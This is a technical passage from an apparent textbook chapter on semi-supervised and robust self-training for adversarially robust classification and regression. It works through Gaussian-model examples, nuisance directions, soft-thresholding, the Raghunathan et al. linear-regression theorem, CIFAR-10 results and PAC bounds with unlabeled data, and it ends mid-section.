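A web search for frogs and trucks also returns photographs of neither. Carmon and colleagues model this by letting only a fraction α of the m unlabeled inputs contain any signal. The others are pure noise with mean zero and the same variance σ², and the learner cannot tell which is which. It pseudo-labels and averages all of them, which gives

θ_fin = αγμ + δ,

where γ now refers to the pseudo-labels of the relevant inputs only. An irrelevant input adds as much noise as a relevant one, so δ is about as large as before while the signal has shrunk by a factor of α. The signal ratio s then follows

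1/s² ≈ √(n₀/d) + n₀/(α²γ²m).

To keep the same signal ratio, the total number of inputs must grow by a factor of 1/α², and the number of relevant inputs by a factor of 1/α. Theorem 3 of Carmon and colleagues confirms this scaling with upper and lower bounds on the error when d/n₀ is large enough. With n₀ labels and m ≥ 288ε²√(n₀d)/α² unlabeled inputs, the expected robust error is at most 10⁻³. If every coordinate of μ equals 1 and m is below a small constant times ε²√(n₀d)/α², the same procedure has an expected robust error of at least ½(1 − 1/d).

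The table applies this to the earlier example with d = 10⁸, n₀ = 1 and ε = ¼.

| Relevant share α | Inputs typically needed | Relevant inputs among them | Inputs required by Theorem 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,840 | 1,840 | 180,000 |
| 1/2 | 7,400 | 3,700 | 720,000 |
| 1/10 | 184,000 | 18,400 | 18 million |

For α = 1/10, a learner that could discard the irrelevant inputs would need only 18,400 inputs in total. Keeping them raises that number because pseudo-labels on pure noise are no better than random guesses, so the average behaves as if 47% of all pseudo-labels were wrong.

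The lower bound applies only to this one-round procedure, and a learner can manage with far fewer inputs by using a first round to filter out irrelevant ones. In the last row of the table, about 7,700 inputs are enough for a signal ratio of 6. On fresh inputs, the resulting classifier's scores, measured in standard deviations, cluster around +6 and −6 for relevant inputs and around 0 for irrelevant ones. Discarding everything between −3 and +3 removes 99.7% of the irrelevant inputs and almost none of the relevant ones. By this rough calculation, a second batch of about 8,800 inputs is then enough, for a total of 16,500 instead of 184,000.

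Unlabeled data can also contain a misleading signal. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Unlabeled Out-of-Domain Data*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied self-training when the unlabeled classes have different means from the labeled ones. They measure the mismatch as the distance the class means have moved, divided by the distance between the two unlabeled classes. If the mismatch is below a constant that is at most ¼, a fixed number of labels and on the order of ε²√d·log d unlabeled inputs give a robust error of at most 1% in high dimension. If the mismatch can be ½ or more, the worst-case robust error is at least 49%.

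To see why ½ matters, suppose the unlabeled classes are centered on ρ and −ρ, so that the mismatch is ‖ρ − μ‖/(2‖ρ‖). A value below ½ means that ρ is closer to μ than to zero, so ρ must point at least partly along μ. Above ½, ρ can be perpendicular to μ. In that case, averaging the pseudo-labeled inputs gives a classifier that separates the unlabeled classes but is useless for the labeled ones.

### Noise that is stronger in one direction

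Photographs differ in brightness for reasons that usually have nothing to do with what they show. To model such a nuisance, add normal noise with standard deviation κ along one direction u, perpendicular to μ. The covariance of the inputs becomes

σ²I + μμᵀ + κ²uuᵀ,

so the variance is σ² + ‖μ‖² along μ and σ² + κ² along u. If κ² exceeds ‖μ‖², the leading eigenvector is u. The position of an input along u is independent of its class, so a spectral classifier that uses u has a standard error of exactly 50%. The one-label theorem of Zhai and colleagues does not apply here because it assumes equal noise. Collecting more unlabeled inputs only makes the learner more certain of the wrong direction, and extra labels can't help if it uses them only to choose between u and −u.

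The unlabeled inputs contain enough information to avoid this mistake. They form two clumps along μ and a single bell curve along u, but the spectral method uses only variances, so it cannot detect the difference. A few labels also solve the problem if the learner keeps the two leading eigenvectors and checks which one separates the labeled examples. With ten labeled examples, u separates them perfectly by chance only 0.2% of the time.

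Self-training can reduce or amplify the nuisance. When the noise is equal in all directions, the average of p_i·z_i is biased toward the intermediate classifier θ_int. With a general noise covariance Σ, it is biased toward Σθ_int instead, which exaggerates the weight that the intermediate classifier gives to the noisiest directions.

One round is easy to calculate if the batch is fresh and so large that all other noise averages out, and if σ is negligible next to κ. Let t be the intermediate classifier's signal ratio, now counting the nuisance as noise, so that its standard error is Q(t). Measured in standard deviations, its score on an input is yt + g, where g is a standard normal variable that comes from the nuisance. The pseudo-label p is the sign of this score, and its averages with y and g are

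average of p·y = 1 − 2Q(t), average of p·g = 2φ(t),

where φ(t) = e^(−t²/2)/√(2π) is the height of the bell curve at t. The new classifier therefore has weight (1 − 2Q(t))‖μ‖ along μ and 2φ(t)κ along u. Multiplying these weights by ‖μ‖ and κ and dividing gives its signal ratio:

t_new = (‖μ‖²/κ²) · (1 − 2Q(t)) / (2φ(t)).

For small t the second factor is close to t, so each round multiplies the signal ratio by about ‖μ‖²/κ², as in the power method. If κ is larger than ‖μ‖, the classifier gets worse. For large t, φ(t) is tiny and the nuisance almost disappears, because it rarely changes a pseudo-label. The table shows the case κ = 2‖μ‖.

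| Standard error at the start | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0002% | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 5% | 14% | 34% | 46% |
| 16% | 36% | 46% | 49% |

The break-even point is a standard error of 2.6%. In the example with d = 10⁸ and n₀ = 1, a learner typically needs about 60 labels to get past that point with this nuisance added, whereas one label was enough without it. If κ is smaller than ‖μ‖, every start that beats chance improves.

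*Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2020) proves a similar result for a gradient-based version of self-training. In its setting, irrelevant features correlate with the label in the labeled data but not in the unlabeled data. The irrelevant features can have any normal distribution, and the useful ones form well-separated clusters. If the initial classifier is fairly accurate and doesn't rely too much on the irrelevant features, self-training reduces their weight almost to zero.

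Chen and colleagues also describe two ways the method can fail. If the classifier ignores the useful features, its loss falls when it puts more weight on the irrelevant ones, because this pushes every score away from zero and makes the classifier more confident. The same can happen to a very accurate classifier if most inputs are far from the boundary and a small isolated group is near it. The distant inputs then have almost no influence on the weights, and the small group shifts the weights toward the irrelevant features. To exclude this second case, Chen and colleagues assume that the clumps have no abrupt edges, so some inputs lie between the two groups.

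### Accurate classifiers that are not robust

In the examples so far, the goal of self-training was a high signal ratio, which was also enough for robustness. A high ratio is not enough when much of the signal is spread over coordinates that the adversary can overwhelm.

Let σ = 1 and ε = 0.2. One coordinate of μ equals 2, and 400 others equal 0.1. The classifier θ = μ, which has the lowest possible standard error, has

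- signal μᵀθ = 4 + 400 × 0.01 = 8,
- length ‖θ‖ = √8 ≈ 2.83, and
- adversary's deduction ε‖θ‖₁ = 0.2 × (2 + 40) = 8.4.

The classifier with weight vector μ has a standard error of Q(8/2.83), about 0.2%. Its robust error is Q(−0.4/2.83), about 56%, which is worse than always giving the same answer. A classifier that uses only the strong coordinate has a higher standard error of Q(2), about 2.3%, but its robust error is Q(1.8), about 3.6%. The weak coordinates contain half of ‖μ‖², so using them helps on unmodified inputs. But the adversary can shift each of them by twice its mean, so that on average they all favor the wrong class.

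The model of Carmon and colleagues requires ε to be below ½, which excludes this case. When the example is rescaled so that ‖μ‖² = d, its ε is about 1.4.

Better pseudo-labels can't fix the averaging learner here, because even with true labels and unlimited data, the average of y_i·x_i converges to μ, which has 56% robust error. Dan and colleagues make the same point about the averaging classifier of Schmidt and colleagues. In a simulation with 50 coordinates, most of them no larger than ε, that classifier's robust error leveled off above the optimum even with thousands of labeled examples.

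The best weights follow from the formula for robust error. The learner wants to maximize

(μᵀθ − ε‖θ‖₁) / (σ‖θ‖).

A nonzero weight θ_j should have the same sign as μ_j, and it then adds (|μ_j| − ε)|θ_j| to the numerator. If |μ_j| is at most ε, this is never positive, so the best weight is zero. For the remaining coordinates, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that the ratio is largest when |θ_j| is proportional to |μ_j| − ε. The best linear classifier is therefore θ = η, with

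η_j = sign(μ_j) · max(|μ_j| − ε, 0),

and its robust error is Q(‖η‖/σ). This operation, which moves every coordinate toward zero by ε and stops at zero, is known as soft-thresholding. In the example it leaves 1.8 in the strong coordinate and zero everywhere else. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, show that the same weights remain optimal among linear classifiers when one class is more common than the other, with an adjusted threshold.

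Dan and colleagues prove that when the classes are equally common, no nonlinear classifier has lower robust error than the soft-thresholded one. Suppose the adversary subtracts a fixed vector z, whose coordinates are at most ε in absolute value, from every positive input and adds it to every negative one. The shifted classes are centered on μ − z and −(μ − z). Any classifier's robust error is at least its standard error on these classes, which is at least Q(‖μ − z‖/σ). Setting z_j to μ_j, capped at ε in absolute value, gives μ − z = η, so this lower bound equals the robust error of the soft-thresholded classifier.

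The argument extends to unequal noise. For a noise covariance Σ, the adversary chooses the z that minimizes (μ − z)ᵀΣ⁻¹(μ − z), and the optimal weights are Σ⁻¹(μ − z). The factor Σ⁻¹ reduces the weight of noisy directions, so this classifier would also avoid the brightness problem. But the learner must estimate Σ within each class, and Dan and colleagues' guarantee for their estimator is useful only with many more labeled examples than dimensions.

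In the example, self-training succeeds once its second step accounts for the adversary. Suppose the intermediate classifier is θ = μ, with only 0.2% of its pseudo-labels wrong. The table compares the robust error of the plain average with that of the same average after soft-thresholding, using typical values.

| Unlabeled inputs | Average only | Average, then soft-thresholding |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 69% | 6% |
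| 400 | 56% | 3.7% |
| Unlimited | 56% | 3.6% |

Pseudo-labels from a classifier with almost no robustness are therefore enough to train a classifier with close to optimal robustness. In exchange, the final classifier is less accurate, with a standard error of 2.3% instead of 0.2%. In robust self-training of neural networks, adversarial training replaces soft-thresholding in the second step.

This conflict between accuracy and robustness depends on the perturbation set. If the adversary can instead move an input by a Euclidean distance of at most ε in any direction, it subtracts ε‖θ‖ from the numerator. This lowers the ratio by ε/σ for every θ, so the most accurate classifier is also the most robust. Dobriban and colleagues prove that this holds among all classifiers when the two classes are equally common. If one class is more common, the best threshold depends on ε, so the two goals conflict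 again.

Unlabeled data from a different source could even help an averaging learner. Suppose the weak coordinates carry no signal in the unlabeled data, while the strong one still has mean 2 or −2. The average then converges to the strong coordinate alone and reaches 3.6% without thresholding. The mismatch, as Deng and colleagues define it, is exactly ½, but it does no harm here because their 49% refers to the worst case. They also state a theorem in which shifted data match or beat data from the original source. In their example, however, the two class means point in the same direction, so any advantage disappears as the data grow and both classifiers converge to the same one.

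### An intermediate classifier at chance level

If half of the pseudo-labels are wrong, the signal cancels, and only the bias toward θ_int remains as the number of inputs grows. The final classifier therefore converges to the intermediate one, so the learner gains nothing from the unlabeled data.

How accurate the intermediate classifier must be depends on the distribution. With equal noise, repeated rounds worked from an initial error of 46%, but with the nuisance direction they worked only when it was below 2.6%. The conditions for proven guarantees can be stricter than necessary. For normal noise, the theorem of Frei and colleagues requires an initial error of at most about 0.16%.

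Other results guarantee only that self-training does not make a classifier worse than one trained on the labeled data alone. *Self-Training*, a survey from 2022, describes such a result for linear classifiers. The result assumes that each pseudo-label's probability of being wrong, which may vary from input to input, stays below some limit under ½. The brightness example can break this assumption, because an input with an extreme nuisance value gets a wrong pseudo-label almost half the time.

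### Classes that do not form clusters

Unlabeled inputs can show where a class boundary might be only if the inputs are sparser there. Suppose each input is a single number, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct label is positive above some unknown value c. The adversary can move an input by ε = 0.05. For any threshold between 0.05 and 0.95, 10% of inputs lie within 0.05 of it, so the stability term is 10%. Because this term is the same for all these thresholds, unlabeled inputs can't help the learner find c, and it needs labels. If its threshold is off by 0.2, the robust error is 25%, compared with 10% for the best threshold.

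If instead there are no inputs between 0.4 and 0.6, and c lies in that gap, any threshold between 0.45 and 0.55 has a stability term of zero. The learner can find this range from unlabeled inputs alone, and one labeled example from each side then gives a robust error of zero. A single label is enough if the learner already knows that the two sides have different labels, as it does in the Gaussian model. But if ε exceeds 0.1, which is half the width of the gap, every threshold in the gap has unstable inputs near it.

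The cluster assumption generalizes this example to any data where inputs in the same cluster have the same label, so the decision boundary should run through regions with few inputs. Robustness also requires that the allowed perturbations do not move an input from a cluster of one class into a cluster of another.

*Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (2020) uses a more precise version called expansion. It requires that adding all the neighbors of any small set of inputs from one class makes the set more probable by some factor above 1, where neighbors are inputs that differ only slightly from those in the set. This rules out small groups of inputs that are isolated from the rest of their class. If the learner also trains its final classifier to give neighboring inputs the same answer, self-training can correct some of the wrong pseudo-labels.

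For example, suppose the intermediate classifier mislabels 10 out of 100 frogs, and these 10 have 20 correctly labeled frogs as neighbors. A classifier that gives all 30 the same label contradicts 10 pseudo-labels if that label is "frog" and 20 if it is the wrong one. Choosing "frog" contradicts fewer, so the learner corrects the 10 mislabeled frogs. If the 10 frogs had no neighbors outside their own group, the learner could keep their wrong labels without contradicting any pseudo-labels. The survey *Self-Training* reports that tests with a neural network that generates artificial data also gave the expansion assumption some support.

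Clusters alone don't determine the labels. Suppose the unlabeled inputs form four equally large, well-separated clusters at the corners of a square. The classes could be left and right, top and bottom, or the two diagonal pairs. All three divisions are stable against small perturbations and have the same input distribution. Without further assumptions, the learner needs a labeled example from every cluster, which takes about eight randomly chosen labels on average. The Gaussian model avoids this problem because it has only two clusters, one for each class.

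Whether the inputs contain information about the labels may also depend on the direction of causation between them. Moore, Shim and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Learning under General Causal Models*, describe a conjecture from earlier work that unlabeled inputs can help when the label causes the features, but not when the features cause the label. Other researchers have since proved the conjecture for a class of parametric models. The Gaussian model is a favorable case because it draws the class first and then generates the input around that class's mean. Handwritten digits are similar because the writer chooses the digit before writing it.

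In the Gaussian model, the label determines the distribution of the inputs, but when a bank approves loans according to income and debt, the inputs determine the label. The bank could change its rule without changing who applies, so nobody could infer the rule from a million applications without decisions. Those applications could still be used to measure how often a small change in reported income alters the output of a model that imitates the bank. Training on them could therefore make the model very stable while it still approves people the bank would reject.

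## Robust self-training in linear regression

In linear regression, as in the loan example, unlabeled inputs contain no information about the rule that produces the labels. Even so, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) proved in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* that, under certain conditions, robust self-training makes a linear model robust without worsening its predictions on unmodified inputs.

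Raghunathan and colleagues wanted to explain why adversarial training lowers a network's standard accuracy on CIFAR-10. They found that the drop shrinks as the number of labeled images grows, which suggests that it comes from a shortage of data. If it came from a conflict between accuracy and robustness, as can happen in the Gaussian model when the signal is spread over weak coordinates, it would persist however much data the learner had. The researchers then looked for the same effect in a model where one predictor is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust.

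### A model with a perfect predictor

Each label is a number, y = xᵀθ*, with no noise. The learner has fewer labeled examples than weights. Because it predicts numbers, both errors are now averages of squared differences. The standard error of a weight vector θ is

average of (xᵀθ − xᵀθ*)² = (θ − θ*)ᵀΣ(θ − θ*),

where Σ is the average of xxᵀ over all inputs. The matrix Σ determines how much a wrong weight costs. An error in the weight of a feature that hardly varies is cheap, and an error in the weight of a feature that varies a lot is expensive. The robust error averages the largest squared difference over the perturbation set B(x). The perturbations preserve labels, so x′ᵀθ* = xᵀθ* for every x′ in B(x), and θ* has zero error of both kinds.

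With so few examples, many weight vectors fit the labeled data perfectly. The standard estimator is the shortest of them. The augmented estimator, which stands in for adversarial training, is the shortest one that also fits perturbed copies of the labeled inputs, each with its correct label.

### How correct labels can increase the error

Extra points can do harm even when their labels are correct. The following numbers, put into a three-dimensional example from Raghunathan and colleagues, show this.

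Let θ* = (1, 0, 1), and let the three features be independent and normal with mean zero and variances 1, 10 and 1. The learner has one labeled input, (0, 0, 1), with label 1. The adversary can shift any input by (1, 1, −1) or (−1, −1, 1), neither of which changes the label.

The labeled example fixes the third weight at 1 and leaves the other two free. The standard estimator sets them to zero, which gives (0, 0, 1). Its only mistake is in the first weight, so its standard error is 1.

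One perturbed copy of the labeled input is (1, 1, 0), again with label 1. Fitting it requires the first two weights to add up to 1 but doesn't determine how to divide that total between them. The shortest solution divides it equally, which gives (½, ½, 1). This halves the error in the first weight but creates an error of the same size in the second, where it adds ten times as much to the standard error. The standard error rises to ¼ + 10/4 = 2.75. With this θ*, the extra point increases the standard error whenever the variance of the second feature is more than three times that of the first.

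In general, let v be the part of the standard estimator's mistake that the extra points remove and w the part that remains. Raghunathan and colleagues show that the standard error falls by

vᵀΣv + 2wᵀΣv.

The first term is never negative, but the second can be. In the example they are 2.75 and −4.5, so the error rises by 1.75. Because v and w are perpendicular, the second term is zero when Σ is the identity matrix, and extra points then never increase the error. They are also harmless if the labeled and perturbed points together determine every weight. Otherwise, extra points can increase the error because the learner minimizes the ordinary length of θ, while Σ determines how much each mistake adds to the error.

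Augmentation can increase standard error by a large factor. In another construction, the input is a single number and the true function rounds it down, so its graph is a staircase. Most inputs are whole numbers, and a perturbation adds a small amount that leaves the label unchanged. The learner fits the smoothest curve made of cubic pieces, which is linear regression in transformed features. At whole numbers, the staircase's values lie on a straight line, and the standard estimator extends that line correctly beyond the training data. The augmented estimator has to be flat just after each training point, so it stays flat after the last one and misses all the higher steps. For a family of such staircases with s steps, the ratio of the augmented estimator's standard error to the standard estimator's grows at least in proportion to s².

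### Staying close to the standard estimator

Robust self-training chooses differently among the weight vectors that satisfy the constraints. It considers every θ that fits the labeled data and gives the same prediction for each input, labeled or unlabeled, and all its perturbed versions. Among these it picks the one whose predictions on unlabeled inputs are closest to the pseudo-labels xᵀθ_std, where θ_std is the standard estimator. It therefore minimizes

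average of (xᵀθ − xᵀθ_std)² = (θ − θ_std)ᵀΣ(θ − θ_std).

This is the formula for the standard error with θ_std in place of θ*. Matching the pseudo-labels therefore keeps the new estimator close to the standard one in the directions where mistakes increase the standard error most.

In the example, the first two weights must again add up to 1. Moving the second weight away from zero adds ten times the penalty of moving the first the same distance, so the learner moves the first ten times as far and arrives at (10/11, 1/11, 1).

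| Estimator | Weights | Standard error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | (0, 0, 1) | 1.00 | 3.60 |
| Augmented | (½, ½, 1) | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| Robust self-training | (10/11, 1/11, 1) | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The augmented estimator trades accuracy for robustness, but robust self-training improves both. Theorem 2 of Raghunathan and colleagues guarantees that the self-trained estimator has a standard error at most that of the standard estimator, and a robust error equal to its own standard error.

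They prove the first part by algebra, but a right triangle gives the same result. Let C be the set of weight vectors that satisfy all the constraints. Linear equations define C, so it is flat, like a line or a plane, and it contains θ*. The self-trained estimator θ_rst is the point of C closest to θ_std when Σ measures distance. The line from θ_std to θ_rst therefore meets C at a right angle, again as measured by Σ. Since θ_rst and θ* both lie in C, the three points form a right triangle, and the Pythagorean theorem gives

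standard error of θ_std = (θ_std − θ_rst)ᵀΣ(θ_std − θ_rst) + standard error of θ_rst.

The first term on the right cannot be negative, so θ_rst is at least as accurate as θ_std. In the example, the equation is 1 = 10/11 + 1/11.

The second part follows from the constraints. A perturbation changes neither the prediction of θ_rst nor the correct label, so an attack achieves nothing.

The learner can enforce these constraints even if there are infinitely many possible perturbations. It looks for a perturbation that changes the current model's predictions, adds the corresponding equation and solves again. Each new equation removes a direction in which the weights could vary, so the search ends after at most d rounds, where d is the number of weights.

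The theorem compares robust self-training with the standard estimator, not with the augmented one. If θ* were (½, ½, 1), the labels in the example would stay the same, and so would all three estimates. The augmented estimator would be exactly right, while robust self-training would have a standard error of 1.84 and the standard estimator would have one of 2.75.

### Where the assumptions enter

The triangle argument assumes noiseless labels, because it requires θ* to lie in C and a noisy label moves C away from θ*. Suppose the label in the example is 1 + e instead of 1. The standard estimator gets the third weight wrong by e, and its standard error becomes 1 + e². Robust self-training must keep the first two weights summing to the third, so it copies part of the noise into them. Its standard error becomes 1/11 + 21e²/11, which is higher than the standard estimator's when the noise is larger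 than the label itself (e > 1).

Robust self-training can work even when labels are moderately noisy. In *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019) simulated a staircase with noisy labels. Adversarial training on small samples increased the standard error, and robust self-training with 1,000 unlabeled inputs removed most of the increase.

The theorem assumes a well-specified model, meaning that some linear predictor fits all the labels and its output doesn't change under any of the perturbations. This is a strong assumption, because if a small move in some direction doesn't change a linear function's output, neither does a large one. The ℓ∞ perturbations of the earlier sections point in every direction, so only θ = 0 satisfies the condition on perturbations. The theorem is therefore not useful for ℓ∞ attacks on the raw inputs of a linear regression.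 It applies when the perturbations leave some directions untouched, or when the model is linear in transformed features, as in the staircase. A linear classifier is less constrained, because only the sign of its score has to stay the same.

For images, the weaker assumption that some accurate and robust classifier exists is plausible. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) found in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that the classes in real image datasets are separated, and proved that such a classifier should therefore exist.

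**Unlimited unlabeled data.** The proof assumes that the learner knows Σ exactly. If it estimates Σ from m unlabeled inputs instead, the triangle guarantees only that θ_rst does no worse on those m inputs. In the example, the expected standard error on new inputs works out as

1/11 + (10/11)/(m − 2).

Twelve unlabeled inputs reduce it to 0.18, and about a hundred reduce it to 0.10. A model with thousands of weights would need many more. Raghunathan and colleagues do not say how many are needed in general.

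The error in the example stays above 1/11 however large m becomes. The extra inputs show only that mistakes in the second weight add a lot to the error. They don't average away noise as they do in the Gaussian model. A learner that ignored the extra inputs and measured closeness to θ_std by ordinary distance would get the augmented estimator, whose error is 2.75. A second round of robust self-training would change nothing, because θ_rst already satisfies all the constraints. Only more labels or more known invariances can reduce the remaining error.

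### Results on CIFAR-10

Raghunathan and colleagues tested the method on networks using the 500,000 unlabeled photographs that Carmon and colleagues had collected. The table shows accuracies for ε = 8/255. TRADES, a training method from Zhang and colleagues, penalizes changes in the network's predictions.

| Method | Unlabeled images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | no | 95.2% | 0.8% |
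| Adversarial training | no | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | no | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Standard self-training | yes | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust consistency training | yes | 83.2% | 56.5% |
| Robust self-training with adversarial training | yes | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| Robust self-training with TRADES | yes | 89.7% | 63.1% |

Robust self-training beat the corresponding supervised method on both standard and robust accuracy. With adversarial training, it recovered 4.5 of the 7.9 points of standard accuracy that supervised adversarial training had lost. The theorem would predict no loss, but standard accuracy was still 3.4 points below standard supervised training and 4.6 points below standard self-training on the same images.

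Robust consistency training uses the unlabeled images only to make predictions stable, without pseudo-labels. Its standard accuracy was slightly lower than that of TRADES, which used no unlabeled images. This agrees with the linear theory, in which closeness to the standard estimator protects accuracy.

With weaker attacks, robust self-training no longer reduced standard accuracy. For a smaller network and ε = 2/255, standard accuracy was 94.6% after standard training, 92.7% after adversarial training and 95.2% after robust self-training. However, the comparison with standard training favors robust self-training, because the standard network saw no unlabeled images. Robust accuracy was 77.9% with adversarial training and 83.5% with robust self-training. This gain grew to about 15 points when training used only a small subset of the labeled images.

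Robust self-training also helped against an attack that rotates images by up to 30 degrees and shifts them by up to about a tenth of their size. It raised standard accuracy from 95.0% to 95.8% and robust accuracy from 73.9% to 75.1%. Adversarial training does not reduce standard accuracy in this case.

### Noisy labels and more examples than weights

Statisticians have also studied the opposite case, with noisy labels but many more labeled examples than weights. Xing, Zhang and Cheng (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Estimate and Risk Analysis in Linear Regression*, let the adversary move a normally distributed input by a limited Euclidean distance in any direction. A robust model should still predict the original xᵀθ*. No linear model can do this perfectly unless θ* is zero, so accuracy and robustness can conflict. For attacks of medium strength, the most robust weights are

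θ_rob = (Σ + λI)⁻¹Σθ*,

where λ depends on the strength of the attack, on Σ and on θ*. This shrinks the weights most in directions where the inputs vary least. The learner needs labels to estimate θ*, but it can estimate Σ from inputs alone.

Let σ² be the variance of the label noise and R an upper limit on the length of θ*. With n labeled and m unlabeled inputs, the best achievable squared distance to θ_rob in the worst case is of the order of

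the larger of dσ²/n and dR²/(n + m).

Without unlabeled inputs, the second quantity is dR²/n. If R² = 10σ², nine unlabeled inputs per labeled one reduce the bound tenfold, and label noise then limits further improvement. The result requires the inputs' variance to be neither very large nor close to zero in any direction, and the noise not to overwhelm the signal. For weak attacks, θ_rob equals θ*, and errors in Σ have little effect.

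Knowing Σ helps only if the estimate of θ* is accurate. In a simulation with 300 weights, 200 labels and a sparse θ*, in which most weights are zero, knowing Σ exactly reduced the error under attack from 1.14 to 0.99 for a learner that favored sparse weights. It raised the error from 1.58 to 2.71 for a learner that used ordinary least squares, which is unreliable with so few labels. *Robust Linear Regression* (2023) extends this approach, which estimates θ* and Σ first, to attacks measured in any norm, and reports an error under attack within a factor of 1.1124 of the optimum.

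Unlabeled data can be more useful if it includes something related to the label. Xing, Song and Cheng (2022), in *Unlabeled Data Help*, give the learner d₁ features to predict from and d₂ extra features that it sees only during training. In one of their experiments, the task is to infer a person's gender from a yearbook portrait with the center cut out, and the missing center provides the extra features. The learner first uses unlabeled data to learn to predict the extra features from the others, then uses labeled data to learn to predict the label from those predictions.

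In linear regression with normally distributed features, the excess error of this method is of the order of

σ²d₂/n + A²(d₁ + d₂)/(n + m),

where m counts unlabeled inputs that come with the extra features. The formula requires θ* to be a combination, with coefficients of total length A, of the d₂ directions that link the two sets of features. Unlabeled data reveals those directions, so the labels only have to determine d₂ coefficients instead of d₁ weights. With d₁ = 1,000 and d₂ = 10, this could reduce the number of labels needed by a factor of up to 100. Unlabeled inputs without the extra features don't improve the rate in the classification version of the problem, though they can improve the constant in front of it.

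The extra features also lead to better pseudo-labels for adversarial training. A simulation used a Gaussian mixture with five features, two extra features, 100 labeled examples and 20,000 unlabeled inputs. The table shows how many percentage points the robust error was above the optimum for two common loss functions.

| Labels used for the 20,000 inputs | Squared loss | Logistic loss |
|---|---|---|
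| Inputs not used | 0.96 | 1.25 |
| Pseudo-labels from standard training | 0.91 | 0.55 |
| Pseudo-labels that use the extra features | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| True labels | 0.05 | 0.002 |

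## How many labels are needed when nothing is assumed about the distribution

Most of the label savings described so far depend on assumptions about the data, such as that the inputs form two Gaussian clusters or that the labels contain no noise. Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, the standard framework of learning theory, makes no such assumptions. The learner is given only a set F of classifiers and the perturbation set B(x) of every input, and its guarantee must hold for every distribution of inputs and labels. The robust error of its classifier must be within ε of the lowest in F, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the examples. Here ε is the permitted excess error, not the size of a perturbation.

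*A Characterization of Semi-Supervised Adversarially Robust PAC Learnability* (Attias, Hanneke and Mansour, 2022) proved that unlabeled inputs can replace labels assuming only that some classifier in F is perfectly robust on the distribution.

### Counting inputs and counting perturbation sets

Without an adversary, the number of labels a learner needs depends on the VC dimension of F, written VC below, which is the largest number of inputs that F can label in every possible way. For example, if F consists of the classifiers that answer "positive" above some threshold, it can label a single number either way, but it cannot label the smaller of two numbers positive and the larger negative, so VC = 1. The learner needs on the order of (VC + log(1/δ))/ε labels in the realizable case and (VC + log(1/δ))/ε² in the agnostic case.

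In ordinary learning, unlabeled inputs don't reduce the number of labels needed by a comparable amount. Suppose the data consist of 1,000 inputs that functions in F can label in every possible way. A learner can't infer one input's label from the labels of the others or from a complete list of the inputs, so it has to see labels for most of them.

An adversary changes this count. To be robust on an input, a classifier must give the same answer throughout B(x), and if two perturbation sets overlap, it cannot give them different answers. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, therefore introduced a second dimension, which Attias and colleagues call VC_U. It is the largest number of inputs whose entire perturbation sets F can label in every way. It is never larger than VC, and it can be much smaller:

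- Let F contain every possible classifier of numbers between 0 and 1, so that VC is infinite. If the adversary can move an input by 0.05, two inputs can robustly receive different labels only when they are more than 0.1 apart. At most ten inputs fit, so VC_U = 10.
- Let F contain the linear classifiers on inputs of length at most 1, in 10,000 dimensions, so that VC = 10,001. If the adversary can move an input by a Euclidean distance of 0.1, VC_U is about 1/0.1² = 100, whatever the dimension.

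### The two-stage algorithm

The algorithm of Attias and colleagues has the same outline as self-training, with one extra step at the start.

1. For every classifier f in F and every input x, it checks whether f gives the same answer throughout B(x). If not, it replaces f(x) by a star, which counts as a mistake whatever the correct label is.
2. From the labeled examples, it learns an intermediate classifier with a standard error of at most ε/3, using the starred versions of the classifiers in F.
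3. It gives each unlabeled input a pseudo-label from the intermediate classifier.
4. It runs a supervised robust learner for F on the pseudo-labeled inputs, which returns the final classifier.

The stars add no robust error, because an adversary can cause a mistake at those inputs anyway. A perfectly robust classifier has no stars on inputs that occur, so it still has zero robust error after the first step. But the starred classifiers are much less varied. They can produce every star-free labeling only on sets of at most VC_U inputs, so step 2 needs on the order of VC_U/ε labels, ignoring logarithmic factors.

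In step 2, Attias and colleagues use a method that works out each new prediction from the whole labeled sample, then combine many such predictors by majority vote. The resulting intermediate classifier therefore need not belong to F. They avoid the usual approach of picking a classifier that makes no mistakes on the labeled examples, because such a classifier may have stars almost everywhere else.

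Deriving the error bound takes three steps. Let h be the intermediate classifier, g the final one, and f* a classifier in F with zero robust error.

- Measured against the pseudo-labels, f* makes a robust mistake only where h gave a wrong label. Its robust error there is at most ε/3.
- The supervised learner comes within ε/3 of the best classifier in F, so the robust error of g against the pseudo-labels is at most 2ε/3.
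- Replacing the pseudo-labels by the true labels changes the outcome only on inputs that h mislabeled, which adds at most another ε/3.

The robust error of g is therefore at most ε/3 + ε/3 + ε/3 = ε. Each of the two learning steps fails with probability at most δ/2, so the probability that either fails is at most δ.

In this argument, h doesn't need to be robust, but it has to be far more accurate than in the Gaussian model, where a learner could succeed even if 16% of the pseudo-labels were wrong. Without assumptions about the distribution, the errors might all fall where they do the most harm. For a target error of 10⁻³, h can then be wrong on at most one input in 3,000.

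The first two steps alone give low standard error with on the order of VC_U/ε labels and no unlabeled inputs, provided F contains a perfectly robust classifier. This holds even if VC is infinite. Assuming that a robust classifier exists makes ordinary learning easier, much as a wide gap between two classes makes it easier to find a line that separates them.

### A problem that needs no labels at all

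The saving can be as large as one likes. The following example adapts a construction of Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro. (In the version that Attias and colleagues print, every input that can occur is positive, so a constant classifier is already perfect.)

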